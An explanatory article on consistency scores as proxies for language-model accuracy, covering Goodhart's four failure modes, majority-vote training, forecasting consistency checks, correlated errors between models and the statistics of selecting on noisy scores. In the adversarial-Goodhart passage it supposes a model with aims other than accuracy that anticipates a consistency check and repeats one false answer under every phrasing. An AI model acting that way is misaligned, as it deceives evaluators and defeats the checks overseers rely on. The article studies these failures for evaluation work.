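# How Consistency Scores Fail as Targets: Regressional, Extremal, Causal and Adversarial Goodhart Effects

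## Consistency scores, accuracy and the four ways a proxy fails

A consistency score measures how well an AI model's answers agree with one another and is computed without knowing which answers are right. Researchers use such scores to evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and increasingly to train them, in areas with no answer key. They want to know the models' accuracy, or how close the answers are to the truth, but they cannot measure it in these areas, so they use the consistency score as a proxy. A proxy can be a decent measure and still fail once someone optimizes it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the problem into four mechanisms (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), and consistency scores are vulnerable to all four.

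### Two families of score

One family of consistency scores compares a model's answers to logically related questions. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 0.5 probability of winning an election and, when asked separately, a 0.6 probability of not winning. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. A set of answers' violation is the amount by which it breaks a relation it should satisfy, and a violation of zero means the answers are consistent.

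One could simply report the excess of 0.1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure it in money instead. They treat the forecasts as prices quoted by a market maker, and they define the violation as the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against those prices, whatever happens in the election. For an event with forecast p and its negation with forecast q, the guaranteed profit is

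V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, this comes to about 0.01. The trader moves the two prices to roughly 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to 1, and earns about one cent for each dollar with which the market maker subsidizes the market. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the violation is 0.01 or more, so this pair only just fails. The formula gives larger violations for inconsistencies near certainty. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but their violation is about 0.057, more than five times as large.

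Negation is the simplest of the ten rules. Others require that two phrasings of one question get the same probability, and that an event never get a higher probability than something it implies. A rule for conditional forecasts requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both P and Q.

The other family measures agreement across repeated attempts at a single question. Suppose a model answers one mathematics problem 16 times, with some randomness in how it generates text, and ten of the final answers are identical while the other six differ from them. The agreement is the share of answers that match the most common one, here 10/16, or 0.625. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a vote of this kind to improve answers. The method samples varied reasoning paths and keeps the most common final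 answer, regardless of how each path reached it.

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the majority vote as a training signal. Their majority-vote reward gives 1 to every response whose answer matches the most common answer and 0 to the rest, so in the example ten responses get 1 and six get 0. A gold reward, which requires the answer key, would instead give 1 to each correct response. The two rewards are identical whenever the majority is right. If the majority is wrong and two of the other six responses are correct, the rewards differ on 12 of the 16 responses.

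Neither calculation depends on the truth. A forecaster who gives 0.1 to an event and 0.9 to its negation has a violation of zero. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If the event happens, the forecast of 0.1 scores 0.81, while the inconsistent forecaster's 0.5 scores 0.25. Similarly, all 16 attempts at a problem can produce the same wrong number.

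### Scoring without an answer key

Consistency scores are still useful for forecasts because developers can compute them before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028, and a developer can use it today to compare two forecasting systems by their violations. Testing on past events instead is hard to do cleanly, because only the model's developer knows which news reports were in its training data.

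In other fields the obstacle is human ability. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses chess as its main case. Anyone can see who won a game, but no human can say whether a superhuman program has valued a single position correctly. Still, an amateur can see that rotating or mirroring the board should not change the value of a position without pawns or castling. Fluri and colleagues found positions where doing so changed the winning chances estimated by Leela Chess Zero, a leading program, by up to 69%. They ran similar checks on bail decisions, where a court never learns whether a suspect it jailed would have reoffended, and people disagree about the right decision anyway.

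The difficulty with mathematics problems is mostly that someone has to produce the correct answers, and the supply runs out as problems get harder. Majority-vote training uses no correct answers, and it can work very well. Zuo and colleagues used it to raise the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the same method lowered the model's score from 29.1% to 27.7%.

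If two answers contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong, however clever the model is. Fluri and colleagues claim no more than this, and they add that the check cannot identify which answer is wrong. Logic does not guarantee that consistent answers are correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, notes that a majority-vote label comes from the model's own distribution of answers, so it offers no independent guarantee of correctness. Anyone who ranks or trains models by consistency is therefore relying on the observation that more consistent models have tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found such a correlation among the forecasters they tested, though its strength varied considerably between consistency rules.

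### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law concerns statistical regularities of this sort. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 paper reprinted in 1984, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart had seen this happen at the Bank of England, where he had estimated a stable relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used it to argue that interest rates alone could control the quantity of money, but the relation broke down within a couple of years.

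This slogan does not explain why the measure fails, and the remedy depends on the reason. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect more narrowly, as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy caused by optimization. In their model, a system can be in many states s, each with a value G(s) on the goal and a value M(s) on a metric. The person in charge, whom they call the regulator, can observe M(s) but not G(s). The regulator picks a threshold c and permits only states with M(s) ≥ c, so raising c means optimizing harder.

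For consistency scores, a state can be one answer or one whole model, and G is accuracy. M is agreement, or the negative of the violation, since lower violation is better. Permitting only states with M above c could then mean accepting only answers on which at least 14 of 16 attempts agree, or deploying only models whose average violation stays below some limit.

### The four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart comes from random noise in the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant write M = G + ε, where ε is a normally distributed random error. States with M above a high threshold tend to have both a high G and a high ε, so their G is predictably lower than their M. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height. The team gets better players than it would by drawing lots, but not as good as their height suggests. Selection still raises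 G, but by less than it raises M, and this happens with any metric that isn't exact. When many models are compared on consistency scores, the one with the lowest violation leads partly by chance, so its lead in accuracy will be smaller.

Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous, because here further selection can make things worse. In one version the relation between metric and goal is different on the two sides of some value a:

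G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a.

Suppose that all past observations lie below a. An analyst who studies them learns, correctly, that G equals M + x. But if y is far below x, the first states past a have a higher metric and a lower goal than the states just before it, and the analyst could not have predicted this from the earlier data. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. In their other version, the underlying relation never changes, but the analyst has simplified it. The metric contains an error term that is negligible in the familiar region and large outside it, like the higher powers dropped from a polynomial because they hardly matter for small values. Similarly, consistency scores may track accuracy well over the range that ordinary models show but stop doing so near 100%, a level that a model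 may reach on hard problems only by repeating one mistake.

Both of these can happen when the regulator only chooses among options. The causal mechanism requires the regulator to act on the system in a way that moves M without moving G along with it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's bluntest example, a teacher changes the grades, which does nothing for learning and makes the grades useless as a measure of it. In a subtler one, a teacher coaches pupils in test-taking. That skill contributes to the results of two different tests, so both may go up, but each becomes a poorer guide to the other. This can happen even if the regulator misunderstood nothing beforehand, since the original correlation may have been real until the intervention changed what produced it. In the election example, replacing the forecast of 0.6 by 1 − 0.5 brings the consistency violation to zero but doesn't change the accuracy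 of the forecast for the event itself. Agreement is just as easy to manufacture, because switching off the randomness in text generation makes all 16 attempts at each problem come out the same, whether right or wrong.

Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with its own goals who responds to the regulator's metric. In one variant, the regulator creates the incentive. In the standard example, which may not be true, the authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's metric. In another variant, the agent receives no incentive and exploits the regulator's selection. Let the regulator's metric be M = G + X, where X is some feature unrelated to the regulator's goal G, and let the agent choose states by its own goal multiplied by X. Across all states, that product may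 be uncorrelated with the agent's goal. Among the states that pass the regulator's threshold, X tends to be high and the correlation is positive, so the regulator's filter advances the agent's goal. A model that had some aim other than accuracy, and that could anticipate a consistency check, might give one false answer and stick to it under every phrasing. The agent could also be a human developer who knows how a leaderboard computes its ranking.

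Which Goodhart effects apply depends partly on whether a score is used for selection or intervention. Selection means choosing among existing answers or models by their score, without changing them. A company that measures the violations of twenty models and deploys the best one is selecting, and so is a user who takes the majority answer out of 16. Both are exposed to regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects do not arise, because measuring a score does not change whatever produced it, and adversarial effects arise only if some agent has shaped the candidates with the check in mind. Intervention means changing a model or its outputs so that the score rises. The most important case is training, where each step favours some responses over others, as selection does, but also changes the model that will produce the next responses. A training run can therefore show regressional, extremal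 and causal effects at once, and researchers sometimes disagree about how to label a given failure.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimization gets stronger, the mechanisms tend to appear in roughly this order: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If this is even approximately right, a score that has held up under mild selection could still fail under stronger optimization.

### How training on a score works

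A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, this distribution is called the policy. Sampling means drawing a response at random from the policy, so 16 attempts at one problem can differ. A reward is a number assigned to each response. A policy update slightly changes the model's parameters, which are its numerical weights, to make highly rewarded responses more probable.

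Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, describe a common version of the procedure, known as GRPO. At each step they draw a batch of 256 problems and sample 16 responses to each. Every response then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of its group of 16. (Some implementations also divide by the group's standard deviation.) In the running example the average majority-vote reward is 0.625, so the ten majority responses have an advantage of +0.375 and the other six have −0.625. The direction of the update is the sum

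Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ∇ log π(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the i-th problem, yᵢⱼ the j-th response to it, Aᵢⱼ the advantage of that response and π the policy. The symbol ∇ marks the gradient, the change in parameters that raises the probability of the response fastest. The sum thus pushes the parameters towards the majority responses and away from the others. If all 16 responses agree, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing. And because one set of parameters produces the answers to every problem, an update that comes from one problem also shifts the answers to the rest.

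A majority-vote reward always favours the most common answer. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes such rewards as favouring what the policy already prefers. Sharpening, or training that concentrates a model's probability on such answers, raises agreement whether the answers are right or wrong.

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far training has moved a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it for two distributions P and Q as the sum, over all outcomes x, of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). Here P is the trained model's distribution of outputs and Q is the starting model's, and the divergence is zero when the two are identical. Many training methods penalize or cap it. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) frames the problem as maximizing the proxy reward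 while keeping the KL divergence within a limit K.

KL divergence is also a rough measure of how hard someone has optimized, good for comparing two runs of one method but misleading across methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, about 1.8 for n = 16, while reinforcement learning needed a far larger divergence to optimize by the same amount.

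With consistency rewards, a tight KL budget can also do far more to block a correction than to stop the model from concentrating on a wrong majority answer. If the starting model's probabilities match the shares in the example and only final answers count, putting all the probability on the majority answer, which began at 0.625, gives a divergence of log(1/0.625), or 0.47. Putting it all on the correct answer, if that began at 2 in 16, gives log 8, or 2.08.

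## Measuring how well the score tracks accuracy before optimizing it

A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but a model can be consistent and still be wrong. Whether consistent models and consistent answers tend to be right is therefore an empirical question. Anyone who plans to optimize a consistency score should first test this on questions with known answers.

Fluri and colleagues, who introduced the method with chess and bail tests, rely only on the fact that contradictory answers cannot all be correct. Each check uses a relation that the true answers to a set of questions must satisfy, and the tester searches for questions where the model's answers violate it. For example, the world record for the 100 metres can only fall, so forecasts of the record for successive years should never rise. The pass rate depends on how hard the tester searches. In about 20% of 200,000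 random chess positions without pawns, rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela Chess Zero's evaluation by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. A genetic algorithm that evolved positions to produce contradictions found up to nine times as many failures as random search.

The chess tests also gave weak evidence that consistency and skill go together. When the program searched eight times as many positions per move, which makes it stronger, its consistency failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

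### Consistency and accuracy among forecasters

Paleka and colleagues looked for the same link among language models that forecast events. They used only questions that resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended, so that the data could not include the outcomes. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. A language model then turned these into sets of logically related questions, 500 sets for each of ten rules, and every forecaster answered each question separately. The forecasters came from eight language models, most of which they tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

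For each rule, they correlated the forecasters' average violations with their Brier scores. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The table gives the correlations for the arbitrage metric, the guaranteed trading profit described earlier. F is the forecast probability.

| Rule | What it requires | Market questions | News questions |
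|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), if P and Q mean the same | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P implies Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | F(P and Q) lies between F(P) + F(Q) − 1 (or 0, if higher) and the smaller of F(P), F(Q) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | F(P or Q) lies between the larger of F(P), F(Q) and their sum (or 1, if lower) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
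| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues used a second metric, which measures how many standard deviations a set of forecasts lies from what a consistent but slightly noisy forecaster would produce. The combined correlations were higher with this metric, at 0.85 for the market questions and 0.66 for the news questions.

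Thousands of questions went into these figures, but each correlation has only one data point per forecaster. Paleka and colleagues list 15 forecasters and left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25, which is what answering 0.5 every time would earn. At most 14 points remain. A confidence interval for a correlation r from n points comes from Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3).

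With n = 14, the standard error is 0.30. The 95% interval is 0.76 to 0.97 for the conditional rule's correlation of 0.92, and −0.75 to 0.21 for negation's −0.36. For the combined correlations, it is −0.05 to 0.81 for the lowest, 0.49, and 0.58 to 0.95 for the highest, 0.85. These intervals are too narrow because the formula assumes the forecasters are independent, but the same model with and without reasoning counts as two. If the data carry only as much information as eight independent forecasters would, the interval for 0.49 runs from −0.33 to 0.89.

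The negative result for negation and the lowest combined figure may thus both be due to chance. The conditional rule has better support. Its highest coefficient, 0.92, is also the highest of all 40 (ten rules, two metrics and two sets of questions), so luck probably inflated it, but its other three coefficients are 0.87, 0.71 and 0.69.

The conditional check plausibly does better because a forecaster can't pass it by answering 0.5 to everything. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a forecaster passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks perfectly. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and its violation of 0.07 is seven times the threshold for failure. A check that a forecaster can pass without knowing anything is unlikely to be a good measure of what it knows.

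### Ability as a common cause

More capable models may be both more consistent and more accurate, even if consistency and accuracy are otherwise barely related. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result. For comparison, they correlated the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The correlations were 0.38 for the news questions and 0.55 for the market questions, both lower than those for combined violations on the same questions. Violations therefore seem to provide some information about forecasting that a general test doesn't. But this is weak evidence because there were so few forecasters, and the interval for the 0.38 correlation runs from −0.19 to 0.76.

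A more direct test is the partial correlation, which estimates how closely violations (V) and Brier scores (B) would be related among models of equal ability (A):

r(V,B given A) = (r_VB − r_VA · r_AB) / √((1 − r_VA²)(1 − r_AB²)).

For the market questions, r_VB is 0.62 and r_AB is 0.55, with MMLU errors as the measure of ability. If violations and MMLU errors correlated at 0.7, the partial correlation controlling for ability would be 0.39, and 14 forecasters would be too few to distinguish that from zero.

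Training results fit the idea that improving a model's forecasting skill also makes it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for forecasting reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's arbitrage violations on the checks of Paleka and colleagues by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" rule, but increased them on negation. It is less certain that making forecasts more consistent improves their accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to be consistent, accuracy did not reliably improve, although a newer method in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) lowered both violations and Brier scores.

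For stock market forecasts, the correlation is higher than any of Paleka and colleagues' combined figures. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They measured incoherence as the profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked, which ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents across the models. They then compared the models' order on this measure with their order by Brier score and found a rank correlation of 0.91.

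That figure may not carry over to other subjects. The Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, presumably because daily returns are almost unpredictable. Knowledge helps a model little on such questions, so its score suffers mainly from erratic probabilities, which are what an incoherence measure detects. Andrews and Sarkar also found that irrelevant details in the prompt could raise incoherence tenfold, so scores are comparable only if every model gets the same prompt.

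A correlation across very different models also overstates how well the score distinguishes between similar ones. Suppose violations and Brier scores correlate at 0.62 over a wide range of models, and the models on a developer's shortlist have a third of that spread in violations. If the relation is linear with equal scatter throughout, the correlation within the shortlist is only about 0.25.

With other scores, the correlation can even be negative. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten leading models produce something to a specification, then checked whether the same model's later answers fitted the specification. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then have to solve it. The more consistent models also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed clinical mistakes, even after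 Mancoridis and Hitzig controlled for benchmark performance. Those mistakes came from AI models, so a model that resembles the original ones might do badly on this test without being less accurate in general. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a new consistency score in a new field correlates positively with accuracy.

### Correlation within one model

The correlations so far can help someone choose between models. But a developer who wants to filter one model's answers, or reward the consistent ones in training, needs to know whether that model's more consistent answers are more accurate than its less consistent ones.

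Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, provides data on both. Seven models read short records, such as the past reliability of several news sources, and estimated the probability of an event X. In separate calls they also estimated the probability of each possible state z of some hidden factor, such as whether a source is careful, and the probability of X in each state. By the law of total probability,

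P(X) = Σ_z P(z) P(X given z),

so the direct estimate should equal the one assembled from the parts. Potash measured the gap between them in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and knew the true probability of every event because he had constructed the problems.

Across the seven models, the rank correlation between the size of this gap and the error of the direct estimate was 0.85, based on Potash's averages. Within individual models, the correlation was between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of the correlation within models is arithmetic, because two estimates that differ by 1 must have errors that add up to at least 1. The size of the gap also can't be used to tell which estimate is less accurate. When the two differed widely, the direct estimate was usually worse for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the assembled estimate was usually worse for Claude Haiku 5.5.

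Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from persistent inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. After he removed the variation due to wording, about 0.11 remained for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini, so averaging repeated answers would remove much of GLM's inconsistency but leave most of Gemini's. These estimates are rough, but Gemini's direct answers were also much further from the truth, with an average error of 0.73 against GLM's 0.41.

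### The jury theorem and repeated answers

For repeated answers to one question, the classic argument that agreement indicates truth is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out, it assumes two options and voters who are equally competent, more likely to be right than wrong, and independent of one another. If each of n voters is right with probability p, and n is odd, the majority is right with probability

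Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 75% of the time, and 101 such voters about 98% of the time. Voting amplifies incompetence just as efficiently. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right only 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%.

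A majority with a large margin should be especially likely to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority leading by d votes is right as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ). With p = 0.6, an 8–3 majority is right 88% of the time, and a 40–10 majority is wrong about five times in a million.

Repeated samples from a language model do satisfy one of the assumptions. Once the question and the model are fixed, each sample is an independent draw. The trouble is that p differs from question to question, and the theorem applies to each question separately. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 30% of the time on the other half, so that a single answer is right 60% of the time on average. A majority of 11 is right almost always on the first half but only 8% of the time on the second. That makes 54%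 overall, so voting has made the model worse, and adding more votes brings the figure down towards 50%. Whatever draws the model to a wrong answer on a given question, such as a misconception in its training data, affects every sample. (With more than two possible answers, the correct one needs to be only the most common, not above 50%, but the same problem arises when it is not.)

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how far real models depart from the ideal. Fifty-three people on a computer science course ran models from the 2025 GPT-4.1 family on GPQA science questions and AIME mathematics problems. They sampled 50 answers to a question each time, 265,000 in all. Agreement correlated with the correctness of the majority answer in every comparison, but only at 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1 had agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of GPQA cases, but its majority answer was wrong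 in 48% of those. An agreement of 0.8 means 40 of 50 votes. At that margin, the theorem predicts five errors in a million when p = 0.6 and there are two options. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had lower average agreement on GPQA than GPT-4.1 (0.82 against 0.89), but its majority answers were right slightly more often (52% against 48%), so a developer choosing between them by agreement would have picked the less accurate model.

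Larger models do not necessarily make fewer errors of this kind. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 further samples. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed level or increased slightly. As models grow, agreement between samples therefore fails to reveal a larger share of their errors. Tan and colleagues also tested a standard detector that flags questions when the sampled answers vary in meaning. Given one wrong and one right answer, it ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 82% to 92% of the time when the error was inconsistent. For self-consistent errors this fell to between 36% and 54%, no better than guessing and sometimes worse.

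Written reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) isolated the effect of reasoning by using Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off without any change in their weights. Across two model sizes and five benchmarks, reasoning raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, that probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

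This overstates the harm to majority voting, because reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct shrank by a factor of 2.7. On the mathematics set, voting recovered about a quarter of the remaining errors in both modes. But when a reasoning model is wrong, the level of agreement among its samples is less useful for detecting the error.

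### Errors that models share

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much polling several of them can help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap on two public leaderboards with more than 350 models in total. On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed.

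Tan and colleagues report much less overlap. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which a Qwen model made a self-consistent error. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues consider only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all the Qwen model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the Llama model answered correctly. A second model can therefore expose many errors that repeated sampling misses, but it doesn't count as an independent vote.

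The cost of this dependence follows from a formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026). If N voters are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between two voters' correctness is ρ, the share of correct votes has the variance

p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

If ρ = 0, this variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, but if ρ is positive, it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. N correlated voters therefore reduce the variance only as much as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters would.

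*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this calculation to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and roughly 94% for a simulated panel with the same error rates but independent votes. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. Some of the models' errors may be defensible readings, since people do not always agree about such sentences. But this hardly explains why all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence predicts fewer than one.

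Questions with a definite answer show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

### A test to run before optimizing

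Which correlation to measure depends on how the score will be used. To choose between models, a developer should correlate the score with accuracy across models about as strong as the candidates, and compare the result with how well an ordinary benchmark predicts accuracy. To filter or reward answers, the developer needs the correlation across questions within the particular model, which published correlations across models cannot replace. It also helps to recalculate the within-model correlation on hard questions alone, because on a mix of easy and hard questions the score may track accuracy only by separating the easy questions from the hard ones.

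The labelled sample should be a random draw from the field where the score will be used, and as close as possible in difficulty to the questions that nobody can check. For forecasts, that means using questions that have just resolved. In other fields, it usually means paying experts to label the answers. The labels should not come from another language model. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models because they mark shared errors as correct. With such labels, shared errors would make the consistency score appear to track accuracy better than it does.

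About 320 labelled questions are enough to estimate a within-model correlation of 0.3 to within about 0.1. The precision of a correlation across models is limited by the number of models. A correlation of 0.49, the lowest combined figure of Paleka and colleagues, would need 17 independent models for its confidence interval to exclude zero. Few developers have that many comparable candidate models, so most will be unable to show that the score can rank their candidates.

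It is worth counting errors separately among the most consistent answers, because optimization will produce more answers like them. Suppose the developer can tolerate an error rate of 10% among answers with an agreement of 0.8 or more. In a random sample of 100 such answers, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is just below 10% if four are wrong and above 10% if five are wrong.

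The project should stop if the interval for the relevant correlation includes zero, or if the error rate among the most consistent answers is higher than the developer can tolerate. GPT-4.1 on GPQA would pass the first test, with a correlation of 0.20 (interval 0.07 to 0.33), but fail the second, because 48% of its most consistent answers are wrong. A developer choosing between models should also drop the score if an existing benchmark predicts accuracy just as well.

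## Estimating what selection on a noisy score gains

When accuracy is linearly related to the score, with normally distributed scatter, a developer can calculate in advance how much accuracy selection will gain and how far that gain will fall short of the gain in score. Other kinds of scatter can make strong selection useless or harmful, even when the correlation is the same.

### The best of 100 candidates

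Put both quantities on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the candidates, and with higher values better. The score S is then the negative of the violation, and accuracy A is the negative of the Brier score. If S and A are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

A = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of S. Since Z averages zero whatever the score,

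E[A | S = m] = ρm.

A candidate whose score is m standard deviations above average is therefore expected to be only ρm standard deviations above average in accuracy, a shortfall of (1 − ρ)m.

A developer who picks the highest of n scores uses no information except S, so the winner's expected accuracy is ρ times the expected highest score. For n independent candidates, that score is

κₙ = ∫ x n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

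where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. It comes to 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.508 for 100. The table applies the last figure to three of the correlations that Paleka and colleagues found between violations and Brier scores.

| Checks | ρ | Expected accuracy of the winner | Shortfall | Chance that the winner is less accurate than the average candidate |
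|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten rules, market questions | 0.62 | +1.55 | 0.95 | 3% |
| All ten rules, news questions | 0.49 | +1.23 | 1.28 | 8% |
| Negation, news questions | −0.36 | −0.90 | 3.41 | 83% |

If the candidates' Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, selection at ρ = 0.62 improves the expected Brier score by 0.031, while a perfect selector would improve it by 0.050. At ρ = −0.36, the developer would do better to choose at random, and adding candidates would make the choice worse. All three correlations are uncertain. Over the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.49, the gain ranges from −0.13 to +2.03 standard deviations.

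The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates, so improving the score often helps more than adding candidates. At ρ = 0.49, going from 16 candidates to 100 raises the expected gain from 0.87 to 1.23. A score with a correlation of 0.69 would achieve about the same gain with only 16 candidates. Running more checks reduces only the noise from using a limited set of questions. If R is the correlation between scores from two independent sets of checks, an unlimited number of checks would raise ρ to ρ/√R, which is 0.69 for ρ = 0.62 and R = 0.8. The remaining scatter comes from models that really are consistent but inaccurate, or accurate but inconsistent.

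The normal model also assumes that the straight line continues to 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. None of these correlations comes from more than 14 forecasters, and the highest of 14 normal draws is on average only 1.7 standard deviations from the mean. The model treats the candidates as independent draws from the population where ρ was measured, but 100 versions of one model differ much less from one another. It assumes the scatter is the same size at every level of accuracy. It also sets no upper limit on the score, though no model can do better than a violation of zero.

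### Correcting the forecast without changing the choice

Multiplying the winner's score by ρ is a form of shrinkage, which means pulling an extreme estimate towards the average. Gao and colleagues give the formula in the metric's own units. If the metric is the goal plus independent normal noise, the expected goal lies above its average by the metric's excess multiplied by

Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)).

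This fraction is ρ² instead of ρ because the metric now has a larger spread than the goal. Demski and Garrabrant say that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat, since Bayesian estimation corrects for the noise, but that the calculation is often infeasible.

Shrinkage corrects the forecast but usually doesn't change which candidate wins, because multiplying every score by the same positive number preserves their order. The winner's original score still contains the same lucky error, and its real accuracy is unchanged. *Valuing Winners*, a 2026 analysis of randomized experiments, separates choosing an option from estimating its value, because the loss from a wrong choice depends only on which option the experimenter picks, not on how accurately they estimate its value. Shrinkage can improve the choice when some candidates have noisier scores than others. For example, a score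 of 2.0 from a handful of checks might deserve a weight of 0.3, and a score of 1.5 from thousands of checks a weight of 0.6, giving estimates of 0.6 and 0.9 and reversing the order.

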